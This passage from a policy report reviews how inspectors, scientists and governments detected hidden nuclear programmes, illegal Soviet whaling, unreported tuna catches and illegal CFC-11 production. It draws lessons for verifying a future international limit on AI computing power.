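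Intelligence from national governments provided the explanation. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspection team left. Information about a calutron programme surfaced at about the same time, veterans of the American wartime project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

A second team went to look for the equipment. Iraqi guards kept the team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived without notice at another camp. While guards refused it entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others chased the convoy by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July, Iraq declared three methods of uranium enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of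 natural uranium that it had never reported.

Iraq started the enrichment programme in about 1982, roughly nine years before it was detected. By 1991 Iraq had succeeded or nearly succeeded in making highly enriched uranium with calutrons, according to findings published by the Acronym Institute, although it had produced only a few grams of weapons-usable material. Iraq withheld much about its centrifuges, a more efficient enrichment technology, until Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. It then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, according to exportcontrols.info. By 1998 the International Atomic Energy Agency had a coherent picture of the programme. According to FAS, the agency still warned that finding no sign of further prohibited work did not prove that none existed.

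### Dating plutonium in North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors tested this account with swipe samples. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* explains that an inspector wipes a wall or the inside of a tank with something like filter paper. A laboratory then measures the isotopes in the particles with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. The measurements can show when someone purified the plutonium and how long the fuel had been in a reactor.

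Inspectors can use radioactive decay to date when plutonium was separated. Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes almost all the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about 2^(t/14.3) − 1, which is 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, every clean sample should have dated to that year. Instead, the samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

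The mixture of isotopes provided an independent check. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste should therefore have the same mixture if they came from the same batch of fuel. The traces in North Korea's waste did not match the plutonium it had shown inspectors, so at least one other batch must have gone through the plant.

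Neither test could show how much plutonium was missing, because inspectors could determine a particle's age and origin but not the size of the batch it came from. To work out the amount, they needed the rest of the waste. American satellite images showed that North Korea had disguised what looked like a waste store at Yongbyon. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 its operators unloaded the reactor's fuel without preserving a record of where each rod had been, which removed another way to reconstruct the reactor's history.

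The first undeclared separation took place about three years before the samples revealed it, but the inspectors found the contradiction within months of gaining access. They never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and froze the plant under a deal with the United States in 1994, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It also built a uranium enrichment programme. *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (Hansen, 2011) reports that American intelligence took longer to confirm this programme than the plutonium work.

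### Environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors first used environmental sampling in Iraq in 1991, and the IAEA made it part of ordinary inspections in 1996. David Donohue, who ran the agency's clean laboratory in Austria, told Reuters that the laboratory grew out of the Iraqi inspections, which had shown the need for a way to find undeclared nuclear work. The basic sampling tool is a cotton pad ten centimetres square. The IAEA says its laboratories can detect a picogram (a trillionth of a gram) of uranium or plutonium.

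Sampling works best where inspectors already suspect a building. Some reprocessing plants release enough krypton-85, a radioactive gas, for a monitor to detect it more than 100 km downwind. Centrifuge plants release very little. The National Academies also compare how conspicuous plutonium and uranium production would be. A reactor that made plutonium for ten bombs a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. A centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for ten bombs could fit into 10,000 square metres and run on about 300 kilowatts, like many large commercial buildings. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw somewhat over a megawatt with its cooling, so hiding a data centre of that size would be more like hiding the centrifuge plant than the reactor.

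In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work. A state that adopts it must report on fuel-cycle research, uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples. They can also ask to sample elsewhere in the country. The agency combines the results with commercial satellite images, trade data and tips from national intelligence services. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but adoption is voluntary.

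In the early 1990s the board also changed when states must report new plants. States had needed to supply a design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so they could build a whole enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rule. The new version, modified Code 3.1, requires design information as soon as a state decides to build.

### Iran's Natanz, Kalaye and Fordow sites

Iran began centrifuge work in the mid-1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. It bought designs and parts from a black-market network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. According to Hansen, a former American intelligence official, the United States did not know about Iran's growing cooperation with Khan until 2000, and was watching construction at Natanz in 2001. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant there.

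Natanz had underground halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges, but Iran could argue that building them in secret was legal because it had not yet accepted modified Code 3.1 and no nuclear material had arrived. The clearer violation was that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and used some of it to test centrifuges.

Iran tested centrifuges with uranium between 1999 and 2002 at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. In early 2003 it admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using uranium, and it refused to let inspectors take samples until August. By then it had refitted the building so extensively that the inspectors warned the changes could affect the results. Their swipe samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted to the tests.

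The samples proved that Iran's account was false, but not that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand parts. When Pakistan let the agency examine similar parts in 2005, the results largely supported this explanation. A swipe sample can identify the uranium on a machine without showing where the machine was contaminated.

Iran's centrifuge programme ran for about seventeen years before Natanz was exposed. The plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, became known sooner. Iran told the agency about it in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western governments already knew. Days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence. Their intelligence services had been watching the site for years, while the agency's inspectors were regularly visiting Natanz.

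Iran said it had begun work on Fordow in 2007, which would mean the agency took about two years to detect the plant, but satellite images suggested an earlier start. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Iran had provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from late 2003 until February 2006. It also claimed that modified Code 3.1 no longer bound it, but the agency disputed this.

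### What the agency knows about Iran in late 2026

Iran applied the protocol again under a 2015 agreement with world powers that limited its enrichment. Israeli intelligence discovered that Iran was gathering its old nuclear weapons files in a warehouse, watched the transfers from early 2016, and stole much of the archive in 2018. FDD (2019), an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says Iran chose a commercial district with no link to the programme and posted no round-the-clock guards because guards might have drawn attention.

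The Israeli government then publicly identified another warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, although Iran had already cleared the site. In 2020, after Iran had refused access for months, they found more particles at two other undeclared places. The protocol let inspectors follow up these leads, but the leads had come from intelligence.

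Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

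The agency still has not seen the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members on 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security takes the same view in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Although Iran has formally declared the plant, inspectors therefore know little more about it than they would about a secret one.

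Inspectors have also lost track of material they used to measure. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If enriched further, the 60% stock could provide material for as many as ten bombs. The agency would normally check this stock every month, but it now cannot give its size, composition or whereabouts. In February 2026 the agency noticed regular vehicle traffic outside the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but could not tell from satellite images what the vehicles were carrying.

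The International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has, because its inspectors have been unable to visit the workshops that make them since February 2021. Renewed access would show what is in the workshops now, but it couldn't directly show how many centrifuges had left since inspections stopped. Even a few months' lapse in tracking AI chip production would create the same problem.

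The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites after that year's war. The day after the report, Iran cancelled the agreement on restoring inspections. Since the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, most recently in September.

The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss wider inspections while the US president threatens further attacks. Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

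### Libya's crates and Syria's disguised reactor

Libya also bought from Khan, but it ordered almost the entire programme from abroad. According to Hansen, Libya approached Khan's network in 1995 and received its first delivery, twenty centrifuges and parts for more, in 1997. Inspectors were visiting Libya's declared research reactor at the time, but they had little chance of finding a secret plant because Libya had assembled only a few centrifuges by 2002. Much of the equipment was still in crates or had not yet arrived.

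American and British intelligence exposed Libya's programme by infiltrating its suppliers. The CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman in 2000 to track and undermine Khan's trade. In autumn 2003, acting on a tip, the authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, searched it in Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Western experts visited the secret sites soon afterwards, and Libya renounced the programme that December.

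The first delivery had arrived about six years earlier. The seizure only partly explains Libya's decision, because Muammar Gaddafi had secretly approached Britain in March 2003 to negotiate over his weapons. But the seizure showed Gaddafi that the other side already knew what Libya had bought.

Syria started building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, probably with North Korean help. It hid the reactor inside an ordinary-looking building and omitted the usual cooling tower and visible power cables. Inspectors were visiting only a small declared research reactor near Damascus, and Syria had no Additional Protocol. Israel discovered the project, shared its intelligence with the United States and bombed the building in September 2007. Detection took about six years, and the IAEA received the evidence only in April 2008.

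Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site before inspectors arrived in June 2008. The inspectors still found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

Inspectors could not visit three other places they thought were linked to the reactor until after 2023. In 2025, the agency disclosed that samples taken from one of them in 2024 contained many more particles of processed natural uranium. By the time of this disclosure, Bashar al-Assad had fallen and the new government was cooperating with the agency. The *EU Statement* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) welcomed their contacts but still called for clarity about the Assad government's nuclear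 activities.

Baker finds no known major failure in countries where the strengthened safeguards applied. But this record may partly reflect which states agreed to them, since a state that plans to cheat can decline. Libya and Syria had not accepted them when they hid their plants, and Iran was not applying them when it disclosed Fordow.

The protocol did help to reveal a much smaller violation in South Korea. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the agency that its scientists had secretly used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000.

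### South Africa and the opening inventory

Inspectors who arrive after a country has produced nuclear material for years need to know whether its first declaration is complete. South Africa is the best test case because it cooperated. It built six uranium bombs in the 1980s, began dismantling them in July 1990 and joined the treaty in 1991. It declared its stock of highly enriched uranium that year but did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993.

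According to the National Academies, the agency's inspectors could easily measure the uranium in storage. To find out whether there had once been more, they obtained the enrichment plant's historical operating records and recalculated its output for every day it had run. They also studied design documents, examined the buildings and interviewed former staff and managers.

The calculation works because enrichment does not destroy uranium-235. In the Academies' example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium contains 7.1 kg of uranium-235. A plant might turn it into 4 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 3.6 kg of the uranium-235, and 996 kg of depleted uranium, which contains the other 3.5 kg. If inspectors know how much uranium-235 went in and how much is left in the depleted uranium, they can calculate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant produced.

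South Africa's plant had left about 370 tonnes of depleted uranium in some 600 cylinders. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the material's average uranium-235 content would shift the balance by 37 kg, more than the 25 kg that the agency counts as enough for a bomb. The official accounts understated the uranium-235 in these cylinders, so some uranium-235 appeared to be missing. The inspectors calculated a higher figure, and measurements of selected cylinders confirmed it.

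The agency concluded that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have made, to within less than 25 kg, or about 5% of the declared stock. Measuring every cylinder would have narrowed the margin somewhat, but the agency decided this was not worth the expense. It found no evidence of hidden uranium. But even though South Africa had opened its records and let inspectors visit any relevant site, the remaining uncertainty was close to the amount needed for one bomb.

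Larger programmes leave much larger gaps in the accounts of nuclear material. The United States calculates that it has produced or acquired 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it can account for through its stocks, tests, waste and other losses. That is enough for 350 bombs at 8 kg each. The Academies attribute the difference to errors in measurement, estimates and records. They expect the accounts of any state with nuclear weapons to be uncertain by at least 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium.

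A state could not safely hide an amount as large as that margin. Suppose that inspectors estimate a stock to within plus or minus U and raise an alarm only if the declared amount falls below their 95% range. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a state that hides an amount x escapes detection with probability Φ(1.96 × (1 − x/U)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Hiding a fifth of the margin succeeds 94% of the time, as the Academies also calculate. Hiding all of it succeeds half the time, and hiding twice as much succeeds only 2.5% of the time. By this reasoning, they judge that if inspectors checked only the accounts, Russia and the United States could each confidently conceal enough material for several hundred weapons, and China enough for one or two dozen.

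A compute agreement would begin with the same problem, since states already own large numbers of AI chips. If a state had a million H100-equivalents and inspectors could reconstruct its past purchases to within 4%, it could leave 8,000 out of its declaration with a 94% chance of escaping a statistical check. At the chip speed estimated earlier, those 8,000 could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than four days.

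Chips should be easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Errors in the count would come mainly from lost records, resale, scrapping and smuggling in the years before the agreement. The Academies consider informants much more useful for finding secret production than for finding secret stocks, because a production programme needs at least several hundred people while a handful can guard a store. Chips in a warehouse would be similarly hard to find. Unlike stored plutonium, they go out of date, and the state would have to plug them in to gain anything.

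## False records under whaling, fishing and ozone agreements

Whalers, fishing crews and chemical makers have broken international limits while working in ordinary industries, with their governments under-reporting catches and production. This was simpler than hiding buildings, as Iraq, North Korea and Syria did. The agreements on whales, southern bluefin tuna and ozone-destroying gases all relied on each country's reports about its own industry. A compute limit would have the same weakness if it relied on data-centre operators' usage logs.

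### The Soviet Union's two sets of whaling figures

Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, and it took effect in November 1948. Its governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), set catch limits, closed certain areas and seasons to whaling, protected some species entirely, and banned killing undersized whales and nursing mothers. Whaling countries had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of their catches to a central statistics bureau.

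The Soviet Union ignored most of these rules from 1948 onwards. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) reconstructs Soviet catches from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. The paper estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, 178,726 of which were never reported to the IWC. The table gives its figures for the Antarctic from 1946 to 1986.

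| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Unusually, the Soviet Union reported killing more fin whales than it did. Across the Antarctic and the North Pacific, it recorded about 13,000 whales that it never killed, nearly all of them fin or sei whales. The reason is unclear, but Ivashchenko and Clapham suggest that officials may have needed enough legal catches on paper to account for the oil and meat the fleets produced. If so, they were guarding against the kind of material accounting that later exposed Iraq's violations.

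*Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how the Soviet Union sent false catch figures abroad and kept the true ones at home. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed an estimated 681 right whales, a protected species, and reported 11. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko) describes a fleet that swept the north-western Indian Ocean for two weeks, where almost all its catches were illegal.

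State planners needed the true figures because they paid the fleets by output. Crews that met their production target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary. The level they reached often became the next year's target, so they had to kill more whales to earn another bonus. In 1966 inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet recorded that it had killed 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in violation of the rules and had still missed its target.

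These inspectors were Soviet officials, and their ministry gave them contradictory orders. In 1968 the same fleet received two coded telegrams at once. One said that hunting illegal whales was unacceptable, and the other suggested adding 12,000 tonnes to the production plan. The inspectors warned the captains, who then avoided nursing females and caught nothing for three days. Eventually the ministry told inspectors and managers to work together to meet the plan.

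False reports also led to worse rules. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch the smaller females, which were already more depleted than the males.

### Observers who arrived late

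Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but the scheme did not start until 1972. The Soviet Union caused much of the delay, often with Japan's help. The Soviets declined to discuss observers while some whaling countries were outside the convention, then wanted national catch shares settled first, and later demanded a larger share. They also said observers on their ships must come from communist countries.

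Soviet officials had good reason to fear foreign inspectors. According to a secret report on the 1961–62 season, 60% of the Soviet fleets' kills in the Antarctic broke the rules, and the fleets would lose all of those whales from their catch if inspectors came aboard.

The eventual arrangement put Japanese observers on Soviet fleets and Soviet observers on Japanese ones. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, and its observers were complicit in at least some illegal catches. Crews could also deceive an honest observer. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats radioed ahead when they had killed a forbidden whale. The factory ship's crew then needed to keep the observer elsewhere for about half an hour while they cut up the carcass. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the arrangement's first year.

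Even so, the huge unrestricted catches ended in 1972. Weak observation probably reduced the cheating without ending it. Falling whale numbers may explain part of the change, but Soviet planners had expected observers to make a difference, and thousands of whales are harder to hide from an observer than a few.

### How the true catches came out

Other whaling countries had suspected the Soviet Union since the 1950s. By 1961 it had four fleets in the Antarctic, though two could have taken its share of the catch. In the early 1960s humpbacks off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed so suddenly that only large illegal catches could explain it. Soviet ships also returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale.

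The Soviet catch figures also looked wrong. Three independent scientists whom the IWC had appointed to assess whale stocks found that every other country's catch for a given hunting effort was declining, while the Soviet figures were "all over the place". They ignored most of the Soviet data and used the rest. The convention gave members no procedure for reporting one another's violations, and Norway feared that accusing the Soviet Union would make it leave.

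None of these clues revealed the scale of the cheating, which emerged only through people with access to the true figures. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, Boris Yeltsin's science adviser, told the American biologist Robert Brownell that the Soviet Union had underreported its catches, according to NOAA Fisheries, the US government's marine fisheries agency. Yablokov also told some 1,500 scientists at a conference, in a speech that the introduction to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, likens to a national confession.

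Several Soviet biologists had preserved secret records, and Ivashchenko and colleagues say these made most of the corrections possible. Brownell enlisted former Soviet whale biologists to compile the true catches, and researchers later found more industry reports in Russian public archives. The evidence is unusually strong because it came from officials who had needed accurate figures for their own purposes. But it emerged only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, 45 years after the false reporting began.

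### Tuna sales that exceeded the catch

In the tuna case, the main evidence came from fish markets, while Japan was still catching and selling the fish. Japan eats most of the world's catch of southern bluefin tuna, as sashimi. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed on catch limits in 1985, cut them by about half for 1989, and established the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) in 1993. The captains of Japanese fishing boats recorded their catch in logbooks that almost nobody checked.

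In 2005 the Australian government compared sales recorded in the public records of seven Japanese auction markets with supply estimated from catch reports and customs data. The table shows its calculation for frozen tuna in 2004, as CCSBT (2005) published it. The weights are for gutted fish as sold, except in the last row.

| Step | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Sold at auction | 10,586 |
| All sales of wild tuna, if auctions handled 75% of them | 14,114 |
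| Farmed tuna imported from Australia | 6,815 |
| **Total sales** | **20,929** |
| Japan's reported catch, including boats chartered to New Zealand | 5,193 |
| Imports, wild and farmed | 8,174 |
| **Total declared supply** | **13,367** |
| Sales above declared supply | 7,562 |
| The same as whole fish (multiplied by 1.15) | 8,696 |

Farmed tuna appears on both sides of the calculation, so it cancels out. The excess is then 1.15 × (A/s − W) − J, where A is auction sales, s is the share of wild tuna sold through auctions, W is wild imports and J is Japan's reported catch in whole weight. Nobody had measured s directly. Traders' estimates ranged from 50% to 75%, and Australia used 75% for its main figure. At 50%, the excess would be 16,813 tonnes. Even if all wild tuna had passed through auctions, the excess would still be about 4,600 tonnes, more than three-quarters of Japan's reported catch.

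A convincing estimate had to allow for other problems with the auction figures. Some fish passed through two markets and were counted twice. Traders could keep frozen tuna for years, so sales in one year might come from an earlier catch. Some of the auctioned fish were farmed or imported.

### Japan's objections and the 2006 review

Japan complained that it had received the Australian figures only seven working days before a scientific meeting and had not had time to check them. According to Australia's paper, the country's inquiries also led to a counter-accusation that Australia was exceeding its own quota. Australian fishers catch young tuna and fatten them in sea cages, where the fish are hard to count. The two governments agreed to an independent review of the Japanese market, and the commission also arranged an independent review of the Australian farms.

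The market panel's report is confidential, but *Japanese market update 2009* (Phillips and Begg, 2009) describes its method. The panel started with the sales at each market and subtracted farmed fish, imported wild fish and fish already counted elsewhere. It then added 15% of the total for domestic fish that bypassed the markets, converted the result to whole weight and reassigned the fish to the years in which boats had probably caught them.

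Double counting was the biggest problem. At Yaizu, a port where boats land much of their catch, one estimate was that 17% of sales also appeared in another market's figures, and the other was 64.5%. The disagreement mattered less at the much larger Tokyo markets, where the estimates were 1.8% and 6.7%. The panel could not agree on the details, so it produced two sets of figures.

*Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) estimates the unreported catch at about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. From 1990, this unreported catch was generally larger than Japan's entire reported catch, and in some years more than twice as large. According to the NZ Herald, New Zealand's fisheries minister, Jim Anderton, said Japan was selling fish it had "theoretically not caught".

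The timing supports the charge of cheating. Estimated overcatch was close to zero from 1984 to 1988 and became large soon after the limits began to restrict Japanese boats in 1989. A fault in the market statistics would not explain this timing. But Polacheck and Davies warn that if more fish bypassed the markets than the panel assumed, the estimates would also show overcatch during most of the 1980s, before the limits gave Japanese fishers a reason to cheat.

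Sales records did not show which boats had caught the fish. Vessels from countries outside the commission might have caught some of it, although few had been reported on the main fishing grounds. Polacheck and Davies attribute a significant share to the Japanese fleet, as the commission's scientists did. They had some direct evidence of illegal fishing, because a surveillance flight in December 1996 had found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them Japanese, in an area that Japan had closed.

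Observers on the boats had noticed nothing unusual. Catch rates in the logbooks were close to those that Australian, New Zealand and Japanese observers recorded, and if anything slightly higher. If underreporting alone explained the market figures, crews must have caught two or three times what they wrote down. Polacheck and Davies therefore consider it plausible that boats fished in closed seasons or areas, or recorded southern bluefin as bigeye tuna, which looks similar once frozen and gutted. At most 36% of the fleet's available fishing days fell within the official season. An observer aboard only during permitted fishing can find the logbook accurate and miss violations that happen elsewhere.

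Japan admitted a much smaller violation. In CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season* (2006), it reported catching 7,855 tonnes that season, 1,790 more than its quota. In October 2006 the commission cut Japan's annual allocation from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for 2007 to 2011, according to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2007). Australia kept its 5,265 tonnes. Australia's fisheries minister valued the overcatch at $6–8 billion, according to World Fishing. Two months earlier, *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006) had quoted an Australian official's figure of $2 billion.

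Japan also gave each vessel its own quota, made crews tag every southern bluefin and restricted landings to eight ports with government inspectors. Using the panel's assumptions, Phillips and Begg estimated that unreported catches fell to between 1,047 and 1,601 tonnes in 2008. By then Japan had revised some of those assumptions, saying that farmed and imported fish made up more of the market than before, which would have lowered the estimates further. Phillips and Begg accepted that the market might have changed, but objected that Japan had supplied little evidence and that Japan's new percentages might imply more wild imports than customs had recorded.

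Members are still arguing about how to use market data. CCSBT commissioned another independent study in 2021 because the 2006 method might no longer fit the market. After an expert criticised the formula for estimating Japan's catch, Japan tried updating the formula's inputs each year and giving a range instead of a single figure (CCSBT, 2023). The market analysis in CCSBT (2025) compares catch documents with tag surveys, trade data and company questionnaires. It examines measures such as the proportion of landed and imported tuna sold in the main markets. A sudden change in these proportions could be a sign of unreported fish, but members would still need a catch estimate to judge how many.

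### A banned gas in the atmosphere

Scientists discovered illegal production of CFC-11 without using sales records. Manufacturers once used this gas to make insulating foam, but it destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, apart from narrow exemptions. Governments report their own production, and they had reported almost none since 2006.

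CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades, so monitoring stations far from any factory can measure how much the whole world emits. A simple model treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. In this model, yearly emissions are E = m × (dC/dt + C/τ), where C is the average concentration, τ is the average lifetime of the gas, and m is the mass that raises the concentration by one part per trillion, about 24,000 tonnes.

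In the 2000s the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 averaged roughly 250 parts per trillion and was falling by about 2 parts per trillion a year. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about 55 years in the atmosphere, so natural destruction alone would have lowered the concentration by about 4.5 parts per trillion a year. Emissions must therefore have been adding about 2.5 parts per trillion a year, or some 60,000 tonnes. Most came from old foam, which leaks CFC-11 for decades after manufacture.

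Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. A simple calculation implied that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%. Changes in atmospheric circulation could also slow the decline, and their more detailed simulations suggested that the increase in emissions might be as little as half that size.

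Two other measurements made it unlikely that circulation was the full explanation. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so new emissions in the north raise the northern concentration first, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. The researchers considered whether demolition of old buildings could be releasing more of the gas, but concluded that someone was probably producing it again.

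### From a region to the factories

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, traced much of the increase to eastern China. It used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. Readings at each station stayed at a steady background level in clean ocean air and spiked when the air had recently crossed an emitting region.

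The researchers looked for the source of a spike by using weather data to trace where the air had been during the preceding days and weeks. They divided the region into squares and calculated how much one tonne emitted in each square would raise the reading at each station at each time. The readings form a set of equations, y = Hx + ε, in which y is the list of readings above background, H holds the calculated sensitivities, x is the unknown emissions from each square, and ε is error. Many sources could explain a single spike, but thousands of readings under different winds leave far fewer possibilities. The calculation still needs a starting estimate of emissions and an allowance for faults in the weather model.

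Rigby and colleagues found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They found no significant rise elsewhere, but few regions had suitable stations, so the rest could have come from unmonitored places, including other parts of China.

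The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal substitutes and worked well. New York Times reporters heard similar accounts in Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong. The interviews identified companies and their motives, which air measurements could not do, but what companies said was poor evidence of how much CFC-11 the whole industry used. China's government inspected more than 1,000 foam companies in 2018 and reported only a small number of violations. Neither the measurements nor the interviews show that the government had ordered the production.

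Montzka and colleagues found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021) that global emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to about their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) that eastern China's emissions had fallen by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had been higher than expected after 2013 and declined a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. Leaks from old foam would not produce that pattern, so it strengthens the case that factories had been making new CFC-11 and then stopped.

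Atmospheric measurements could show only the minimum amount of CFC-11 produced illegally, because much of the new gas was still inside foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the stock of CFC-11 yet to escape had grown by 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. The gas eventually escapes, but sealing it in foam delays the evidence and makes the amount produced hard to determine.

### Comparing archives, sales and physical traces

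| | Soviet whaling | Southern bluefin tuna | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Secret records kept by insiders | Sales in public markets | Concentrations in the air |
| Approximate start | 1948 | 1990 | 2012–2013 |
| Public exposure | 1993 | 2006 | 2018 |
| Identified those responsible? | Yes, down to individual fleets | No, though Japan's fleet was the main suspect | A region, then some users through interviews |
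| Largest source of doubt about the amount | Gaps in surviving records | Sales outside auctions and double counting | Gas still stored in foam |

Insiders' archives gave by far the most detail, including the species of whales killed. But the IWC could not use them while the cheating continued, because the people who held the archives could not safely release them. Outsiders had no way to speed up their release.

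Market data were available much earlier, and analysts had raised concerns about them in the late 1990s. The method worked because crews had to sell the tuna to profit from it, most of it went to one country, and that country published its auction figures. It would work less well against a state that secretly used what it had gained. A company that illegally trained an AI model might sell access to it, but an army or intelligence service could keep one for its own use, leaving no sales to count.

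Atmospheric measurements exposed the violation fastest, and they required neither a market nor cooperation from China. They had two advantages that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. CFC-11 has no significant natural source, and scientists had measured it for decades before the illegal production began, so they knew what a normal decline looked like. It is uncertain whether computation leaves as distinctive a trace, since lawful and forbidden work on the same chips both draw power and give off heat.

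## How often and how soon cheating was found

A government deciding whether to sign a compute limit would want to know how likely a rival would be to cheat undetected, and for how long. Researchers can't estimate those odds from single cases, so they have compared many agreements. Stronger kinds of nuclear inspection have no known failures, but few states have tried to evade them, and nobody can count the violations that are still secret.

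### The record of nuclear inspections

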